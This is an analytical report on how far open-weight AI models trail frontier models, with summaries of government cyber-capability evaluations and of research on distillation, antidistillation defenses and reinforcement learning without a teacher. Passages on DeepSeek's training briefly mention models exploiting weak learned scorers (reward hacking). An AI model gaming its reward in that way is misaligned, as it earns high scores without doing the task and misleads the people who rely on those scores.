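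Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, shows how uneven a follower's abilities can be. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in tests by the evaluation company Arena. Axios drew a broader conclusion from the model's performance in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that the model outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and found it especially strong in web design and in writing code for AI chips.

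A week after the launch, the British and American institutes published much less flattering results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The institutes also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

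Later results suggest that the cyber lag has stayed about the same. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI. It matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, although open-weight models had become considerably better at hacking.

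Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag similar to the one in cybersecurity, about seven months, on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index to measure the lag of each record-setting open-weight model when it appeared. It includes both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so it is possible to see how much the lag of a single model depends on the test:

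| Measurement | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own benchmarks | About 2 months | At most 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all fields | About 8 months | About 6 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag varies fourfold depending on the test, far more than the difference between the two models. SPAR similarly found that the gap between the United States and China varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

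Indexes also differ on which models lead. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a follower's model, 55 points, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. That put it behind Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, but ahead of OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, at 53. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were tied for the lead. The rankings differ because each index gives weight to different tasks. Artificial Analysis concentrates on economically useful work, and followers may be closer there than in hacking or abstract reasoning.

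### Gaps that a lag does not include

A time lag measures how long followers took to match a capability, so it leaves out whatever they have not yet matched. For example, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any ExploitBench target. That lag cannot be measured or included in an average until a follower succeeds, and it may turn out to be long. AISI similarly warns that its earlier lag estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had seen.

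Epoch AI also omits unreleased and restricted models, because it can only score models with enough public results. CAISI's July tests give some idea of the difference this makes. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and the restricted Mythos Preview 57%. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by almost twice as much as it trailed GPT-5.5.

Other errors make followers look worse than they are. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty settings can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' results first. AISI did not look for the best settings for open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck.

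The omissions seem more serious than these errors because they concern the most advanced capabilities. A reasonable central estimate is that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 trail the frontier by about six months in general ability. The lag is two to four months on the public indexes most favorable to them and eight or more on some private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be somewhat closer, but the evidence comes mainly from one general index and one set of hacking tests.

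### Trend and cause

These measurements show that followers are months rather than years behind, and that the best of them kept up while the frontier advanced quickly in 2026. They are less informative about small changes in the lag. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, and AISI's fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but a single strong release can cause a change of this size. The safest way to follow the trend is to compare results from the same tester using the same method.

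None of the figures explains why followers trail by as much as they do. The models of catch-up imply that a steady lag is compatible with almost any degree of dependence on the leaders, and differences between followers are hardly more informative. Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months closer to the frontier than Ergo on Raschka's measure, but that might reflect greater use of teacher models, Moonshot's longer run of large releases, or Amazon's narrower aims for Ergo.

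The December figures also come too early to show what the latest restrictions have done. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before Washington's new chip rules and probably before the leaders' crackdown on distillation could have had much effect on its training. If losing access does slow followers down, the effect would first appear in models they train afterward.

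## Experiments on what a student gains from a teacher

Researchers can measure what a teacher contributes directly by training the same model with and without one, or with several different teachers, and comparing the results. They have run many such experiments, but almost always on models far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and often only on mathematics. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size for a leading follower.

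### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained small open models on its answers and announced near parity. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers that were already online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge and coding, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

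The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original Llama model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, did so 83% of the time. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss the factual errors in the students' confident, well-organized answers.

Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers resembling those in the Natural Questions benchmark. Training on them raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing more than half the gap to ChatGPT's 31, though part of the gain may have come from learning the benchmark's terse answer format. Training on the broad collection of conversations lowered the score to 15. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning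 mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, so improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data.

### What reasoning traces changed

Those students saw answers with little of the thinking behind them. A reasoning trace also contains the false starts, checks and corrections, so a student that imitates it can learn methods that carry over to new problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much this matters. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterward. For comparison, it separately trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

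| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
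| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics, though it did much worse in science and programming. Epoch AI estimates that only about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, less than a ten-thousandth of what Thinking Machines used to pretrain Inkling.

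A 32-billion-parameter model scored 26 percentage points higher on AIME, 17 higher in programming and 7 higher in science with a teacher than without one. The teacher was DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter model, so these figures don't measure what a follower would lose if its access to other developers' models were cut. They also leave out the cost of training the teacher. The experiment shows that a small model gains a lot from a much larger one, whoever owns it. A follower with a large model of its own can supply both teacher and student, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning without example solutions.

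Model size also affects how much reinforcement learning helps. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, while its larger models improved substantially. The leading followers train models many times larger than 32 billion parameters, so they would probably lose less without a teacher than the table suggests. A developer that can afford only small models would lose about as much as the table shows if it had no teacher at all, but after an access cut it could still learn from open-weight models.

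Other features of the experiment may make a teacher look less valuable than it is. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning would have improved the distilled students substantially, and a real follower would use both methods. The model without a teacher may also have had indirect help, because Qwen2.5's pretraining data could have included other models' reasoning. To check this, DeepSeek repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So a model can learn to reason without other models' reasoning in its data, but this one scored far below the distilled model of the same size, which reached 55.5%.

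### Using a teacher before reinforcement learning

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models in mathematics with distillation and reinforcement learning separately. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, the reverse of DeepSeek's result. The difference probably comes from the teachers. Most of these students learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been through the same reinforcement learning, so they could learn much less from it than from R1. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, the team also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning, which beat either method alone.

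Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts, but less to raise its accuracy on a single attempt. That is why cold-start data helps. DeepSeek's training algorithm samples 16 attempts at each problem, and a group in which all of them fail has no effect on the model. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%, and reinforcement learning can then make the occasional success reliable.

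On this account, a follower needs a teacher most for problems it almost never solves. If it already solves a problem one time in five, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time, so example solutions add little.

### A scaling law for distillation

The value of a teacher also depends on how much computing the student's developer has. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this in pretraining, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and the older form of distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's full probabilities. They measured each model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. The student's loss $L_S$ follows the formula

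$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of data, and the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a very capable student ends up close to its teacher's loss. The factors in front of that bracket grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore helps up to a point and then makes the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap.

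When a teacher was already available and the budget was limited, distillation produced better students than ordinary training. Ordinary training caught up with enough data or computing, though later for larger students. In this setting, a teacher isn't essential but saves computing, so losing access to one would still hurt a follower that is short of computing.

The savings also depend on who pays for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues approximate the total computing as

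$$3F_S D_S + F_T\,(\delta_1 D_S + 3\,\delta_2 D_T)$$

where $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the computing needed to run the student and the teacher on one token, and $D_T$ is the number of tokens the teacher trained on. The first term covers training the student. Setting $\delta_1$ to 1 adds the cost of running the teacher on the student's data, and setting $\delta_2$ to 1 adds the cost of training the teacher. Setting each to 0 or 1 gives four cases, from a free teacher to one that the developer must both train and run. Running a teacher that needs three times the student's computing per token costs as much as training the student.

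If a developer also has to train the teacher, distilling it into a single student never beats ordinary training. A follower that uses a leader's API avoids this problem because the leader has already paid to train the teacher. After an access cut, the follower would have to train its own, which makes sense only if the teacher is also a product or serves several students, as R1 did. The exact formula may not apply to reasoning traces, because the experiments measured how well models predict ordinary web text.

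### Uneven gains and the choice of teacher

A teacher improves some skills more than others. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student came within 5 points of R1 on MATH-500 but trailed it by 22 in science, where a model needs more stored knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Training that put more emphasis on a teacher's predictions generally improved students' reasoning, with diminishing returns. In pretraining, moderate emphasis tended to improve factual recall too, but recall began to decline when the emphasis was strong. Losing access to teachers would therefore probably hurt the reasoning of a follower's models more than their knowledge.

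Followers would also lose the most where the newest models can do something that others can't. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that distillation can bring massive gains in skills that a follower has no pipeline of its own to train. When he wrote, Claude Opus 4.6 was an unusually good teacher of agentic work, while many models could teach mathematics. He expected Claude's advantage to fade within months.

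The strongest model is not always the best teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), Alibaba's QwQ-32B often produced better students than models with 235 and 671 billion parameters, and R1 often failed to help a student with 3 billion parameters. A teacher's reasoning style also matters. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. Using the briefer teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, perhaps because it skipped steps that the smaller model needed. If the leaders make their models' reasoning more concise to save money, they may unintentionally make it less useful to followers.

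Other results favor strong teachers. The students in *ForkLeft* (2026) are diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. They gained more with every increase in the teacher's strength, with no sign of leveling off. An 8-billion-parameter student gained 1.5 points from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 3.2 points from a 30-billion-parameter one. The gap between student and teacher may explain the disagreement, since R1 was more than 200 times larger than the 3-billion-parameter student that did not benefit from it. Leading followers are close to the frontier and train very large models, so they can probably still benefit from each new frontier model.

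### Old and weaker teachers

After an access cut, the teachers a follower had used would stay the same while its own models improved. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, provide the closest test of that situation. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, with help from teachers that were weaker than the student, equal to it or stronger. Without a teacher, the student averaged 40.1% across 15 benchmarks. The following results are for teachers of the student's own size:

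| Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's own accuracy | Relative change in the student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 37.0% | −0.4% |
| 30 billion | 39.4% | +1.4% |
| 50 billion | 39.9% | +1.5% |
| 80 billion | 41.9% | +1.8% |
| 100 billion | 41.9% | +1.9% |
| 300 billion | 43.2% | +4.3% |

A teacher no better than the student still helped, and so did a slightly worse one, as long as the student also learned from the original text and gave the teacher's predictions less weight. Only the least trained teachers harmed the student. A much larger teacher, with 8 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, improved the student by 2.8%, less than the well-trained teacher of the student's own size did.

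But the benefit of an equal teacher was small. The 1.5% relative gain is a little over half a percentage point, while training a model of the same size on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion added about two points. These students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which stored text from Claude does not include.

A weak teacher may be less useful when the student learns only from its text. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* found that traces from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model could be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter student. But later reinforcement learning may make up for much of a teacher's weakness. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on traces from a teacher whose accuracy they had deliberately reduced by 10% or 30%. After reinforcement learning, these students did almost as well as one trained on traces from the unaltered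 teacher. A deliberately weakened model is not the same as an older one, but the result suggests that a follower could still use traces from a model well below the frontier to prepare a student for reinforcement learning.

A weaker teacher can also speed up training without raising the student's final performance. In *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026), an image classifier with a smaller, weaker teacher reached 65% accuracy after 4 passes through the data instead of 19. The researchers switched the teacher off once the student had overtaken it, because it then limited the student.

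No published experiment appears to measure how quickly stored frontier outputs lose their value as students improve. The results above suggest that this depends more on the follower's progress than on how much time has passed. Old solutions are most useful while the student rarely solves the same problems itself, and they can't cover kinds of task that nobody had given the teacher before the cut. Stored outputs might therefore help most with a follower's next major release. The earlier calculations for an access cut assumed that stored outputs stop helping altogether once the follower reaches its old teacher's level, which may be slightly too pessimistic given what Lu and Liu found.

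A student can also outperform its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw some students achieve a lower loss than their teachers. Their formula cannot reproduce this result because it adds only positive terms to the teacher's loss. Lambert recalls that a Claude Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. If frontier training stalled, followers could therefore surpass the models they had learned from, but to do so they would also need to learn from something else, such as original data or reinforcement learning.

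### Making outputs less useful for training

Short of cutting access, a leader can try to sell answers that customers can use but student models can't learn much from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes changing how a model chooses tokens so that its reasoning traces are poor training material but the model stays useful. In tests described in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the method lowered students' accuracy faster than it lowered the quality of the teacher's answers, but those answers often contained stray, meaningless text.

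Javaheri and colleagues' experiment tested this method with its reduced-accuracy teachers. The method harmed students when they were measured immediately after distillation, the point where earlier studies had stopped. Reinforcement learning then removed almost all of the harm at the two milder settings, and these students still did better than one that had never had a teacher. Only a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86% did lasting damage, and nobody would pay for such a model. Even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a company with competitors.

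As another defense, leading companies' APIs already return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Customers see less of how the model reached its answer, but the summary also helps keep passwords and other sensitive details in the trace from leaking. Javaheri and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well in mathematics as a student trained on the full traces. Summaries of long agentic tasks may leave out more of what a much larger student needs, but no one has tested this.

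Removing more information would also hurt customers, since a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a developer collecting training data. Refusing a whole subject is more effective but affects everyone who works on it. Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5 reportedly stopped one rival's attempt to distill those skills. Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in detecting suspicious patterns across many requests, which would leave individual answers intact. So far, companies seem to find such patterns mostly after the outputs have been collected, and developers spread their requests over many accounts.

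## Experiments on training without an outside teacher

The leading laboratories have no stronger model to learn from, so it must be possible to reach the frontier without an outside teacher. It is less clear how much training without a teacher costs and how far it can take a follower with fewer chips. Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### How one training step works

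DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In each step, the model samples a group of answers to the same question, and a verifier scores them, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

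$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the other 15 has one of −0.26, so a correct answer has a larger effect when correct answers are rarer.

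If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. This is why a model can't learn from tasks it never solves, and why cold-start data helps.

The full objective, which training tries to maximize, limits how much the model can change in one step:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D\Big)\right]$$

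Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit in that step. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second model that is usually about as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

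### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of RLVR without example solutions is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. It used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. Programs compared mathematical answers with a reference solution and ran code against tests. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit its weaknesses, which is called reward hacking.

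Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition started at 15.6%. It ended at 71.0% according to the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, and at 77.9% according to the version published in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and only the most common answer is scored. The Nature version also describes a jump in accuracy after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so additional training may explain its higher final figure.

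The starting accuracy mattered because it meant DeepSeek-V3-Base could already learn from its own successes on many problems. A weaker base model might not have been able to.

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at following instructions. DeepSeek fixed this in several stages, mainly using outputs from its own models. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote them in a more conversational style. The resulting cold-start data was the starting point for R1:

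| Model | Training stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on cold-start data | 59.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples, most of them from Dev2 | 78.1% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
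| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and user preferences | 79.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

Training on the cold-start data lowered the model's mathematics score by 19 points, all of which it regained in the later stages. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the dataset's small size, and says the data was mainly meant to make the model pleasant to use. R1-Zero remained better than R1 at graduate-level science, scoring 75.8% against 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. ARC Prize found almost no difference between the two on its benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, where they scored 14% and 15%. For a base model of this size, then, example solutions mostly improved usability and programming, and did little for mathematics.

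### Whether R1-Zero really had no teacher

After R1's release, the media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it also states that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

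DeepSeek has not published the data, so outsiders can't check this. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told Scientific American he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. He thought other laboratories' replications showed the method worked well enough without them. DeepSeek's experiment on a Qwen model also supports this, because the Qwen model predates the first reasoning model and learned to reason without other models' reasoning in its data.

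R1-Zero is therefore better evidence about an access cut than about a world without leaders. A cut would stop followers from collecting outputs through an API, but answers that users had already posted online would remain, and new ones would appear as long as the public could use the leaders' models. A developer that filtered these answers out of its training data might do worse than DeepSeek did.

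### New abilities or better use of old ones

If RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do, a follower without a teacher will eventually reach a limit that its base model sets. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With $n$ attempts at a problem, $c$ of them correct, the standard estimate is

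$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The trained models beat their base models when both had one attempt at each problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. As training continued, accuracy on a single attempt rose while the range of problems the model could solve shrank.

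For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. After training, it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 and pass@256 are now both 80%, so the model is far more useful even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

Guessing probably doesn't explain the result, although a model with many attempts can guess a numerical answer without valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems the models solved. At least one solution had correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME, though the AIME sample is tiny. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

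Distilled students, by contrast, solved problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts, presumably because the teacher's solutions contained methods that the students had rarely or never produced. If this holds for large models, reinforcement learning can't easily replace what a follower gets from a teacher.

Later experiments qualified the finding. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original was weakest, but it still shrank on some mathematics benchmarks. The team started from a small model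 that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so *ProRL* shows what long reinforcement learning can add after a teacher has helped. That is close to a follower's position just after an access cut, but the experiment does not show that a model could do as well with no teacher at all.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how training could create new abilities. A model can become reliable at small steps it already sometimes gets right, then combine them into solutions it never produced before. For example, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves a ten-step problem 0.6% of the time. If training on simpler problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the ten-step problem 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or an improvement in an old one depends partly on definition.

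The order of the training tasks may be decisive. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning patterns also produce no reward. A curriculum, which moves from easier tasks to harder ones, can get around this if each level prepares the model for the next.

The dispute was still open in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which compares the rival explanations on hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes what reinforcement learning contributes as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". A reasonable reading of the evidence is that short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly sharpens existing abilities, while longer training on well-chosen tasks can extend them. Neither side's experiments suggest that reinforcement learning makes the base model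 unimportant. A follower without a teacher would therefore depend heavily on its own pretraining, and so on its supply of chips.

### Learning from checked answers

The simplest substitute for a teacher is to have the model attempt each problem many times, keep the correct solutions and train on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated this over several rounds in *STaR*, using a 6-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model reached 68.8%, compared with 60.0% when they trained it on the answers alone. They also gave the model the correct answers to questions it had failed and asked it to write reasoning that led to them. Adding this reasoning to the training data raised the score to 72.5%, almost the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. Here an answer key partly replaced a teacher, though it can also encourage reasoning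 that merely sounds plausible.

This approach can produce cold-start data for problems that the model almost never solves, but it takes a lot of computing. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 2,000 attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Doing this for 5,000 problems takes 10 million attempts, nearly twice as many as R1-Zero used in its entire training. A teacher that solves the problems easily would need only a few thousand attempts. A follower without a teacher could reduce the computing by starting with easier problems, but would probably still use more than a follower with one.

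Training a model on selected outputs of its own, or of an earlier version, is a form of self-distillation. While developing R1, DeepSeek trained Dev3 on about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from Dev2 and 200,000 samples of other kinds. Accuracy on AIME rose from 74.0% to 78.1%. The gain did not require a stronger model, because DeepSeek had filtered out Dev2's mistakes. The final round of reinforcement learning then added less than two points in either mathematics or programming, which suggests that the model had little left to learn from DeepSeek's problems.

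Some substitutes for an outside teacher did not work for DeepSeek. It tried tree search, which had helped AlphaGo master the board game Go, to explore partial solutions systematically. Text offers vastly more possible continuations than a Go position does, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge reliably which partial solutions were promising. It also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define, and the scorer was open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without reasoning better.

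### Tasks that a model invents

Training on checked answers requires a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own. It proposed short programming exercises, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given result, and then tried to solve them. A computer ran the programs to check its answers. If the model solved a proposed task a fraction $s$ of the time, the reward for proposing it was $1-s$, or zero if the model never solved it. This favored tasks that were difficult but possible, the same range in which GRPO can learn.

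A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 5 percentage points on programming benchmarks and 15 on mathematics after training without any problems written by people. The average gain across both subjects rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. If this trend continues, the much larger models of leading followers would gain more. But the method needs a program that can check the answers, so it does not extend directly to legal advice or experimental biology.

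In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also removed the outside check. One copy of a model wrote mathematics problems, another answered each several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score in mathematics rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but 5.5 of the 6.5 points came in the first round. As the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the model was increasingly training on its own mistakes. For a follower, checking answers seems to be harder than inventing tasks.

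### Buying examples from people

Human experts can provide solutions to tasks that a model can't solve and a program can't check. American laboratories already buy such work from companies including Surge and Mercor, which pay specialists to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of qualified mathematicians, programmers and doctors who could do the same. Followers probably prefer model outputs because they are cheaper, faster to collect and more consistent.

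Paying people to write training examples need not be prohibitively expensive if they only supply cold-start data. R1 used thousands of cold-start examples. At an assumed price of $200 each, 5,000 would cost $1 million. That is more than three times the $294,000 DeepSeek reports for training R1, but much less than the roughly $6 million it spent on the base model. Examples of long agentic tasks would cost far more, since an expert might need a day or more for each.

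People are also a better source of new knowledge. A model that invents its own exercises may improve its reasoning, but it won't learn an unpublished laboratory technique or how a particular industry works. A teacher's outputs are often a cheap source of expertise that the teacher's developer paid for, so a follower that lost access would have to pay for some of that expertise directly.

### Model collapse

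Errors may accumulate when models are trained on their own outputs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models produced increasingly repetitive and nonsensical text. The researchers called this model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and the output eventually has little variety.

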